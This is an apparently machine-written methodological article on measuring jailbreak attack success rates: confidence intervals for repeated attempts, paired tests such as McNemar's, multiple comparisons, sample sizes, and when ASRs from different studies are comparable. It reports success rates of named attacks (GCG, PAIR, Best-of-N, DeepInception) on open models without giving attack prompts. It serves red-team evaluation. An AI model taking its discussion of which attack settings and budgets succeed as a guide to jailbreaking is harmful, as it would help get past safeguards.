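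The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption. Of the 12 combinations, 9 passed the paper's test of fit, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the three exceptions to borderline p-values or to too many requests with rates near 0% or 100%. The model also gives no weight to x = 0, which implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a system always blocks 20% of requests, its ASR can never exceed 80%, and the prediction will be too high after enough attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but their main results don't use it. Most of the errors they found, however, were underestimates.

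The assumption of independent attempts matters more for security testing, because it excludes attacks that adapt to earlier refusals. Kazdan and colleagues, who fitted a beta-binomial model to similar data a few months earlier, state this exclusion. Their method predicted better than the older practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and K. The straight line sometimes gave success rates above 100%. Their reference data had 10,000 attempts per request, so they could not check probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and neither study therefore shows how well such models predict the result of a million attempts.

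### Why repeated attempts are not independent trials

Repeated attempts also complicate the error bar. Suppose testers run an attack on 1,000 requests with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. They get 5,000 outcomes, but the five outcomes for each request all depend on how difficult that request is. If the attack always succeeds or always fails on a request, the last four runs on it add no information.

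The loss can be calculated from the correlation r between two outcomes on the same request. Let each outcome have variance σ². The variance of the sum of m outcomes contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right].$$

The part in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the total number of outcomes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With five runs and a hypothetical r of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 5,000 outcomes are as informative as about 1,667 independent trials. The true standard error is 1.7 times the one calculated as if all 5,000 were independent, so a nominal 95% interval based on that calculation covers the true rate only about 74% of the time.

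| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3,571 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.33 | 2.3 | 2,143 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1,667 | ±2.4 points |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

If attempts at the same request are independent given x, the covariance between two of them is the variance of x, so r is the share of the single-attempt variance that comes from the choice of requests. When x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is one third. For a Beta distribution, r is 1/(α + β + 1), and the values fitted by Feng and colleagues imply an r between 0.06 and 0.63. An r of 0.5 is therefore plausible but towards the high end, and testers should estimate r from their own data.

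This matters for *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), which studies how much ASRs vary between runs, using four attacks, five open-weight models and five seeds. The paper calculates Wilson intervals with n = 5,000, which it explains as 1,000 prompts times five seeds. It lists the seeds as independent runs, and its explanation of the interval doesn't mention that the runs share requests. But another appendix gives each request its own success probability, and differences in that probability make runs on the same request correlated.

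It is also unclear whether there were 1,000 requests. The main text attributes part of the variation between seeds to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". In most configurations the ASR differed between seeds by up to 20 points. Differences that large would be surprising with 1,000 requests, where the standard error for one seed is at most 1.6 points, but ordinary with 10. Ten requests and five seeds would give 50 outcomes and a Wilson interval of about ±13 points around 50%, or ±22 points if r is 0.5.

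The paper's main result uses the opposite of ASR at K, counting an attack as successful only if the judge labels it harmful on all k calls. Going from one call to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. A stricter rule can never raise the rate, so the direction of the change is certain, but its size is less certain than intervals based on 5,000 trials would suggest. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its labels repeatable, removed the drop.

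Requests that resemble each other, such as translations or paraphrases of one task or several tasks written from one template, cause the same problem even if each is attempted only once. Miller measured the effect on capability tests. For a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. The ratio was 3.05 for a reading test with many questions per passage but only 1.10 for another reading test, so the correction has to be calculated separately for each test set.

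### Correcting the standard error

When every request has the same number of attempts, Miller's recommendation is to average the outcomes for each request and then calculate the standard error across those averages. For groups of unequal size, the clustered standard error does the same job. Apart from a negligible factor, Miller's formula is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\right)^2},$$

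where N is the total number of outcomes, s_{i,c} is outcome i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If the outcomes in a group tend to be high or low together, the deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they largely cancel.

Suppose that 50 requests get five attempts each, and that 20 requests always succeed and 30 always fail. The naive standard error from the 250 outcomes is 3.1 points. In the clustered formula, each successful request contributes (5 × 0.6)² = 9 and each failed one (5 × 0.4)² = 4. The total is 300, and the standard error is √300/250, or 6.9 points. This is the same as for 50 single attempts, because the repeated attempts add no information in this example.

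The bootstrap can make the same correction if it resamples whole requests, keeping each one's attempts together. This also works for ASR at K, for which there may be no simple formula. Resampling individual attempts would break up the groups and reproduce the naive standard error. If the requests come in families, such as translations of one task, testers should resample whole families.

Lowering the model's temperature to make the runs agree doesn't help. Miller warns that it changes the behaviour under test and can turn random variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. More attempts per question would average out the first kind of variation but not the second. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

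Clustered standard errors can also be too small when there are few groups. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them covered the true value less often than they should. The formula estimates the variation between groups from the groups in the sample, and a few groups may happen to be more similar than groups in general. With a single group, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. The number of groups matters more than the number of outcomes, so 10 requests with 500 attempts each are still a small sample.

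Bowyer and colleagues recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the overall rate and the differences between groups together. Their version gives each group c its own success probability x_c:

$$x_c \sim \text{Beta}\left(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\right).$$

Here θ is the overall rate, and d controls how closely the groups cluster around it. The correlation within groups is 1/(d + 1). This is SABER's beta-binomial model with prior distributions on θ and d, so the interval for θ includes the uncertainty about how much groups differ. Of the methods compared, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

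As in the simulations of a single rate, the Bayesian method had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from its own model and priors. Success rates on real requests may not follow a Beta distribution, as SABER's failed fits show. The Bayesian model is still a sensible choice with a few dozen requests or fewer, where the clustered formula is least reliable. With several hundred, the clustered standard error is simpler and doesn't depend on a prior.

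For estimating a single-attempt rate, extra attempts are less informative than extra requests under any method of analysis. With r = 0.5, even unlimited attempts on 1,000 requests provide only as much information as 2,000 requests attempted once. Repeated attempts are more useful for predicting ASR at large K, because that depends on how requests differ. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

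## How do you test whether two attack success rates differ?

Suppose testers run the same attack on two systems, A and B, using the same 100 requests and one attempt per request. The attack succeeds on 30 requests against A and on 20 against B. The Wilson intervals are 21.9% to 39.6% for A and 13.3% to 28.9% for B. They overlap, and the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of 0.10, so many testers would report no clear difference. But that test uses only the two totals, and the testers also know what happened on each request:

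| | Success against B | Failure against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against A | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Failure against A | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The attack worked against A but not B on 12 requests, and against B but not A on 2. A test that uses these counts gives a p-value of about 0.01.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Let SE_A and SE_B be the standard errors of the two rates. Two 95% Wald intervals stop overlapping when the difference between the rates exceeds 1.96(SE_A + SE_B). For independent samples, however, it is the variances that add up, so the difference is significant at the 5% level when

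$$|\hat p_A-\hat p_B| > 1.96\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}.$$

The standard error of the difference, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), is always smaller than SE_A + SE_B. If both standard errors equal SE, a difference becomes significant at 2.77 SE, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.92 SE. For example, 33 successes in 100 attempts and 20 in another 100 have Wilson intervals that overlap by more than four percentage points, but the p-value for the difference is 0.037.

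*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, a test will give a p-value below 5%, but that intervals can also overlap when the p-value is below 5%. For Wald intervals, a lack of overlap still guarantees a p-value below 5% when both systems receive the same requests, because the standard error of the difference can never exceed SE_A + SE_B.

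Narrower intervals can make the visual check more accurate. If the standard errors are equal, two confidence intervals of about 83% just touch when the difference just reaches significance at the 5% level. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found nearly the same figure, 84%, in almost all its simulated scenarios. But the right level changes if the standard errors are very unequal or the samples share requests, so it is simpler to calculate an interval for the difference itself and check whether it contains zero.

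Comparing p-values is a similar mistake. If a defence lowers the ASR significantly on one model but not on another, its effects on the two models may be about the same. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* warns against claiming that studies differ just because their significance levels differ.

### When the samples are independent

Testers need a method for independent samples if each system received its own requests, or if they know only the published totals. The two-proportion z test divides the difference by the standard error it would have if the true rates were equal:

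$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

Here p̄ is the success rate of both samples combined, 50 out of 200, or 25%. The standard error is 6.1 percentage points, z is 1.63, and the p-value is 0.10.

With small counts, Fisher's exact test avoids the normal approximation. It treats the total of 50 successes in 200 trials as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the systems at least as unevenly as 30 and 20, which gives a p-value of 0.14. The test keeps its type I error at or below the stated level but is often too cautious, as Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of the intervals it implies for the odds ratio (the odds of success against A divided by those against B). They also cite Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose priors assume the highest possible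 success rate for one system and the lowest possible for the other, which helps explain the caution.

Newcombe's interval estimates the size of the difference. If the Wilson limits are l_A and u_A for one system and l_B and u_B for the other, it runs from

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}$$

to

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

In the example, this interval runs from −2.0 to 21.7 points. Bowyer and colleagues consider it better than the normal approximation but harder to implement, and they recommend a Bayesian interval for small samples. To calculate a Bayesian interval, testers draw many pairs of rates from the two posterior distributions and take the middle 95% of the differences. In the example, A's rate is higher than B's in about 95% of the draws.

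### When both systems receive the same requests

McNemar's test ignores the 86 requests on which the two outcomes agreed. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of the other 14 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability that 14 tosses give two or fewer heads is

$$\frac{1+14+91}{2^{14}}=0.0065.$$

Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives the exact p-value, 0.013. The mid-p version then subtracts the probability of exactly two heads, which is 91/2¹⁴ or 0.0056, and gives 0.007. This adjustment makes up for the caution of the exact test, whose type I error is usually well below 5%. There is also a version that uses the normal approximation. If b requests succeed against A alone and c against B alone, it calculates

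$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

which is 2.67 here, with a p-value of 0.008.

Pairing helps this much because the same requests tend to succeed against both systems. If success against A told testers nothing about B, they would expect about 6 requests to succeed against both, not 18. The variance of the difference is

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2(p_{AB}-p_Ap_B)}{n},$$

where p_AB is the share of requests that succeed against both. The first two terms add up to 0.37, and the third subtracts 0.24, leaving 0.13. The standard error falls from 6.1 points to 3.6. To reach the same precision with separate requests, testers would need about 285 for each system.

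The gain depends on this correlation, which can't be calculated from the totals. With 30 successes in 100 against A and 20 in 100 against B, the mid-p value can be as low as 0.001 if every request that succeeds against B also succeeds against A, but it is 0.16 if no request succeeds against both. Readers can therefore run a paired test only if the testers publish the outcome of every request.

For an interval, the Bonett-Price method adds one request to each of the two groups that disagree:

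$$\tilde b=\frac{b+1}{n+2},\qquad \tilde c=\frac{c+1}{n+2},\qquad (\tilde b-\tilde c)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-(\tilde b-\tilde c)^2}{n+2}}.$$

The confidence interval for the difference is 2.4 to 17.3 points. It excludes zero, which agrees with McNemar's test, but the true difference could be quite small.

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no outcome per request for each system. If testers make several attempts per request, they can subtract system B's success rate from system A's on each request and calculate the standard error of the average difference across requests. If some requests resemble one another, testers still need to use a clustered standard error.

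### What simulations found about the paired methods

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five tests by adding up the probabilities of all possible outcomes, so its results contain no simulation noise. It covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test's type I error averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although theory doesn't guarantee that it will. The normal approximation went above 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

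Because the exact test is cautious, it needed an average of 113 pairs to detect a difference of 15 points with a probability of 80%, while the mid-p test needed 104. When Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a medical study of 161 patients, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gave 0.035. They advise against ever using the exact test, and the mid-p test does seem the better default, at least where nobody requires a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate.

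Arawjo also chose the mid-p test for binary outcomes, after simulations with synthetic data and real benchmark results. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, designed for numerical scores, detected slightly more of the real differences. But it disagreed with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often as the mid-p test did, so reporting it with that interval would more often give conflicting results.

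For paired intervals, Arawjo's synthetic data gave these results, averaged over samples of 15 to 100 items:

| Nominal 95% interval | Mean coverage | Worst-case coverage | Mean width (points) | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 20.4% |
| Bayesian paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 24.4% |
| May-Johnson, with a minimum width | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21.4 | 23.4% |
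| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 | 25.6% |

Arawjo considered the May-Johnson interval the best on average but rejected it because of its worst case, and chose Bonett-Price.

The Bayesian method in the table comes from Bowyer and colleagues. It puts a uniform prior on each system's success rate and a prior that favours positive values on the correlation between their outcomes. It then draws 10,000 combinations of the two rates and the correlation from these priors and weights each by how well it explains the data. In their simulations, the non-Bayesian paired intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples, while the Bayesian interval did not. As in their other experiments, they generated the data from the same priors that the Bayesian method assumes.

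Arawjo objects that Bonett-Price has better worst-case coverage, makes fewer type I errors and runs much faster. But both type I error rates were well under 5% (1.2% for Bonett-Price and 2.3% for the Bayesian interval), and the lower rate goes with detecting fewer real differences. The worst cases come from only 300 simulated datasets per combination. With hundreds of combinations, the lowest observed coverage would be about 91% by chance even if the true coverage were 95% everywhere. The difference in running time hardly matters, since both methods take a few thousandths of a second or less. On the real benchmark results, the two methods had almost the same interval score (0.351 and 0.352), which combines width with a penalty for misses.

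A more serious objection is that the Bayesian method performs worse beyond about 125 items, probably because fewer of the 10,000 combinations fit the data from a larger sample, so the interval depends on only a handful of them. A better sampling method should fix this without changing the model. Until then, Bonett-Price is the safer default, and the Bayesian method is mainly useful for stating the probability that one system is more vulnerable.

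Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. On the synthetic data, the percentile bootstrap covered the true difference only 88.6% of the time with 100 items. On the real benchmark results, its coverage rose from 83.0% with 15 items to 95.5% with 100. The synthetic data include many cases in which the two systems rarely disagree or almost always disagree in the same direction. A sample from such a case may contain no disagreements, which gives a bootstrap interval of zero width.

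Safety tests often produce such data. A patch may block a few requests that used to succeed and let no new ones through, so all the disagreements are in the same direction. The bootstrap's poor result on the synthetic data is therefore a reason for caution here, even though it did well on typical benchmarks of 100 items.

### Comparing many systems

Eight systems form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. If all eight were equally vulnerable and the 28 tests were independent, each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one type I error would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. This probability is called the family-wise error rate. The tests are not independent, because each system appears in seven pairs, but the family-wise error rate is still above 5%.

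Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00179 for each of the 28 tests. Šidák's correction uses a threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/28), or 0.00183. Šidák's correction can also widen the confidence intervals so that all 28 contain their true differences about 95% of the time. The Bonett-Price interval for the difference between A and B then runs from −2.0 to 21.6 percentage points, which includes zero.

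Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by counting only the hypotheses that can still be true together. If A and B differ, for instance, a third system cannot be equal to both.

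The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/28, and reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values as different. The mid-p value of 0.0074 for A and B would pass if at least four other pairs had smaller p-values. Under Holm's method, 22 other pairs would have to pass first. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for differences worth studying further, where a few false positives do little harm. The family-wise methods are safer for a published claim about specific systems.

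The Romano-Wolf method uses the correlation between tests. It resamples requests, keeping each request's outcomes for all systems together. To set a threshold, it calculates how large the largest of the 28 differences tends to be when no true difference exists. Differences above the threshold count as significant, and the method then repeats the calculation for the rest.

In Arawjo's simulations with synthetic two-way outcomes, Romano-Wolf and Shaffer each distinguished the best system from all the others 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Holm. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, but prefers Shaffer if any system has fewer than five of the rarer outcome. With 100 requests, that exception covers every system with an ASR below 5%. Holm's method is a reasonable choice for most safety tests, since it takes only a few lines of code and has almost as much power.

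The choice of interval matters even after correcting for multiple comparisons, as one of Arawjo's demonstrations shows. A small model classified 120 support tickets with each of eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets at random. Even with Šidák's correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals for the differences between pairs of prompts missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of draws, but they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3%. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%.

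Testers can reduce the correction by planning fewer comparisons. If they only want to compare seven new systems with an existing one, they have seven tests, and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.0071. The p-value of 0.0074 for A and B would narrowly miss it. With Holm's method it would pass if another comparison had a p-value below 0.0071, because the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0083. Testers have to choose the comparisons before they see the results, since picking the most promising pairs afterwards amounts to testing all of them. They need other methods to rank all the systems.

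### How many requests a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose a developer hopes that a new version has cut the ASR from 10% to 5% and wants 80% power at the 5% significance level. With separate requests for each version, the number needed per version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

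The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The rates give (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.0025 = 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 432 requests per version. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the number rises to 578.

With 100 requests per version, the power is only about 27%. A significant result would also exaggerate the improvement, because a fall must be at least about 7 points to be significant at that sample size.

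Shared requests reduce the number, depending on how often the two versions' outcomes differ. If D is the share of requests on which they differ and δ is the difference between the rates, then

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| Effect of the new version | Succeed against old version only | Succeed against new version only | Shared requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
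| Blocks some attacks and admits no new ones | 5% | 0% | 155 |
| Blocks some attacks and admits a few new ones | 6% | 1% | 218 |
| Outcomes unrelated to the old version's | 9.5% | 4.5% | 438 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because 155 requests would produce about eight disagreements, and the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. Developers rarely know D in advance, but they can estimate it from a pilot test or use the second row instead.

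### Showing that two rates are similar

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two rates are equal. If the testers had given A and B separate requests and still got 30 and 20 successes, the difference would not be significant, but its confidence interval would include differences of more than 20 points. A developer who wants to report "no difference" could get that result by testing very few requests.

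In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the two rates differ by at least a chosen margin. Testers first set the margin at the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that A's rate exceeds B's by at least the margin, and one of the reverse. If they reject both hypotheses, they conclude that the rates differ by less than the margin. In practice, testers can check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows an error of 5%.

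Suppose an attack is tried on the same 100 requests against each of two versions. It succeeds on 15 requests against both versions, and on 5 more against each version alone, so each success rate is 20%. The observed difference is zero, and its 90% Bonett-Price interval is −5.6 to 5.6 percentage points. This establishes equivalence for a margin of 6 points but not 5.

Showing that two rates are similar usually takes more data than showing that they differ. If two versions both have a true rate of 10%, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points and 80% power needs about 617 separate requests per version. A margin of 2 points needs about 3,850. As with an ordinary comparison, testing both versions on the same requests lowers these numbers if their outcomes are positively correlated.

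Developers often only need to show that a new version is not much worse than the old one. For this, one of the two one-sided tests is enough, and it is called a non-inferiority test. In the example above, it rules out an increase of more than 5.6 points. Whether a smaller increase would be acceptable depends on the harm the requests could cause, so the developer should choose and justify the margin before running the test.

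## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Tests of a difference between two rates assume that both rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published comparisons of ASRs often break this assumption, and they draw an analogy with clinical trials. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. The 25-point difference can't be attributed to the drug, because more people survive two years than three on any treatment. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise, but they would still measure survival over different periods.

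### The quantity behind the rate

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from its estimand, the unknown quantity it approximates. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand of an ASR by four things: the success criterion (which responses an ideal judge would count as harmful), the distribution of requests, the conditions of the attack (such as what the attacker can see and change), and the rule for combining several attempts. Changing any of these changes the estimand, so two systems can have different ASRs even if they are equally safe.

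Papers sometimes use one name for different estimands. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, "Top-1" ASR means the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. In another, it means the success rate of the best variant. If an attack has two variants and each succeeds on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

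They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that, if testers knew both estimands exactly, the difference between them would support the claim the testers want to make. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its own estimand.

Comparing ASRs across types of harm often doesn't make sense. A higher ASR for requests about adult content than for requests about crime doesn't show that a system is weaker on adult content, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets. If both sets were random samples of what users really ask, the comparison would be meaningful for harm in use. Even when the requests are identical, an ASR could estimate either of the two targets that Keller and colleagues distinguish, performance on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar ones. According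 to NIST's *New Report* on their paper, two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

Validity can fail even when testers follow the same procedure for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test set and checked them against the provider's policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. In one of their examples, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected ASRs are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because most of the judge's errors are missed successes on the first and false alarms on the second.

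### One response against 392

Their main worked example is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model. Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

They had generated one response per request for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked which of the 392 went to the judge. Over 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share on which a single response does. Since GCG produces 500 candidate prompts per request, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to count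 GCG as successful on a request if at least one of 392 of those prompts succeeds.

A confidence interval can't reveal this mismatch, because it describes how far a measured rate may lie from the quantity it estimates, not whether two rates estimate the same quantity. With 100 requests for each attack, the Wilson intervals would be 81% to 94% and 23% to 41%, and the difference would be significant under any standard test. With 10,000 requests each, the intervals would shrink to less than a percentage point either side of the estimates, but the two quantities would still not be comparable.

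To isolate the effect of the sampling settings, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts increased with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success on many requests and raised it slightly above zero on others. This hardly changes the average, but even a small chance per response makes at least one success much more likely over many attempts.

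They also re-ran the baseline of a study that had compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per request, against unmodified requests sent once. In that study, the unmodified requests had a 31% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 attempts at a high temperature, they reached 83%, close to the 88% that the study reported for its best jailbreak. The 83% and 88% came from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable either. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between 31% and 88% to the jailbreak.

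### Rankings that reverse

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many responses each could use per request, while keeping the requests, the system and the judge the same. On Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model, an attack based on rewriting succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with up to 25 responses per request, and one called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%.

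The experiment can't show how much of this reversal comes from the number of responses. To reduce rewriting to five responses, the researchers also cut its separate searches from five to one, which gave it fewer starting points. They claim no statistical significance, because they ran the complete experiment only once and had not validated the judge. Still, the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal by chance, because McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 for both gaps (32 successes against 16, then 8 against 33) however the successes overlap.

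He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-evaluated 11 attacks under a shared limit on calls to the target system. With five calls per request, the TAP attack succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests and the Best-of-N attack on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, though this lead is less certain because the test for independent samples gives a p-value of 0.06. *Fair ASR* recommends publishing the whole curve of ASR against budget, which seems right because any single budget favours some attacks over others.

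They count target calls because every such attack makes them and testers can observe them, whereas only the developer can measure the computation inside a closed system. This choice favours attacks that do most of their computation outside the target. The attack with the highest average ASR (98.7%) averaged only 3.9 target calls per request, but it also made many calls to its own model.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack with the 93-point gap between judges ranked first of eight under keyword matching (96.0%) and last under the language model (2.7%). It also ranked first under a trained classifier (62.7%). But the classifier was not more lenient than the language model on every attack. It counted no successes in 150 DeepInception cases, while the language model counted 56.

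Vicuna had the highest overall ASR under all three judges, so its top rank did not depend on which of them was used. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two systems. For one attack, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Such disagreement can occur even if neither judge made a mistake. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six evaluators, points out that widely used ones define success differently. Judges with different definitions measure different estimands.

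### Variation over an attack's settings

Most attacks have settings, such as a choice of prompt template, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of what this leaves out. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the relative distance between the best setting and the average one:

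$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all settings perform equally and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one tested setting succeeds:

$$\text{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{n},$$

where S(v) is the set of requests on which setting v succeeds. Maple and colleagues measured both for two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests:

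| Attack and system | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

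These differences can change a ranking. Maple and colleagues imagine one attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. The first attack has the higher best ASR, but its mean ASR would be only 16%, compared with 40% for the second.

The VSM depends heavily on which settings the testers include. The nine PAIR settings combine three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. On Mistral-7B, the three settings with three rounds average 59% and have a VSM of 0.14. Including the settings with one or two rounds raises the VSM to 0.425. For bijection learning on the same model, six of the 36 settings share one parameter value and average 66%, while the other 30 average 6%. The VSM is 0.803 across all 36 settings but would have been 0.19 if only those six had been tested. A VSM is therefore hard to interpret without the list of settings,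 which Maple and colleagues also want papers to include.

UC has a different problem, because it makes 36 attempts per request, one with each setting. Some of the gap between 81% and 100% might have appeared even if the researchers had repeated the best setting 36 times. They did not report that comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap exists because different settings succeed on different requests.

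Which measure is appropriate depends on the threat. The best ASR suits an attacker who knows the best setting in advance, and UC suits one who can try them all. The mean describes an attacker who picks a setting blindly, which seems less realistic. Maple and colleagues consider the objection that the best ASR is the right one to report because attackers will use the best setting. They accept that the best ASR matters but reply that an attacker can also try several settings in turn.

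The best ASR also tends to be too high if testers choose the setting and measure its ASR on the same requests. If 36 settings all had a true rate of 50% and independent outcomes, the highest measured ASR would average about 60% on 100 requests. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on some requests and measuring its ASR on others.

### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparisons change one thing and keep the rest the same:

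| Question | Keep the same | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems is more vulnerable? | Requests, attack, attempts, judge | The judge may make different mistakes on each system |
| Which of two attacks is stronger? | Requests, system, attempts, judge | Equal attempts may hide unequal effort elsewhere |
| Does a defence work? | Everything except the defence | Testers may have tuned the attack to the undefended system |
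| How do two judges differ? | Saved responses | Both judges may be wrong |

Judges need to be compared on the same saved responses, because otherwise the way a response is selected can affect the result. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, keyword matching counted a request as a success if any of its responses passed, a separate model chose which response the classifier would label, and the language model judge scored every response and kept the highest score. According to the paper, all three procedures started from the same responses, but the thesis it draws on doesn't fully specify which ones each judge received.

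Allowing only such comparisons would rule out nearly all comparisons between papers, and any with systems that developers have withdrawn. It would also be stricter than Chouldechova and colleagues require, since they hold that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures in English and French, but both can use the same definition of toxic speech. Even an unchanged benchmark doesn't compare two versions of a system fairly if the developer has trained the newer one on it.

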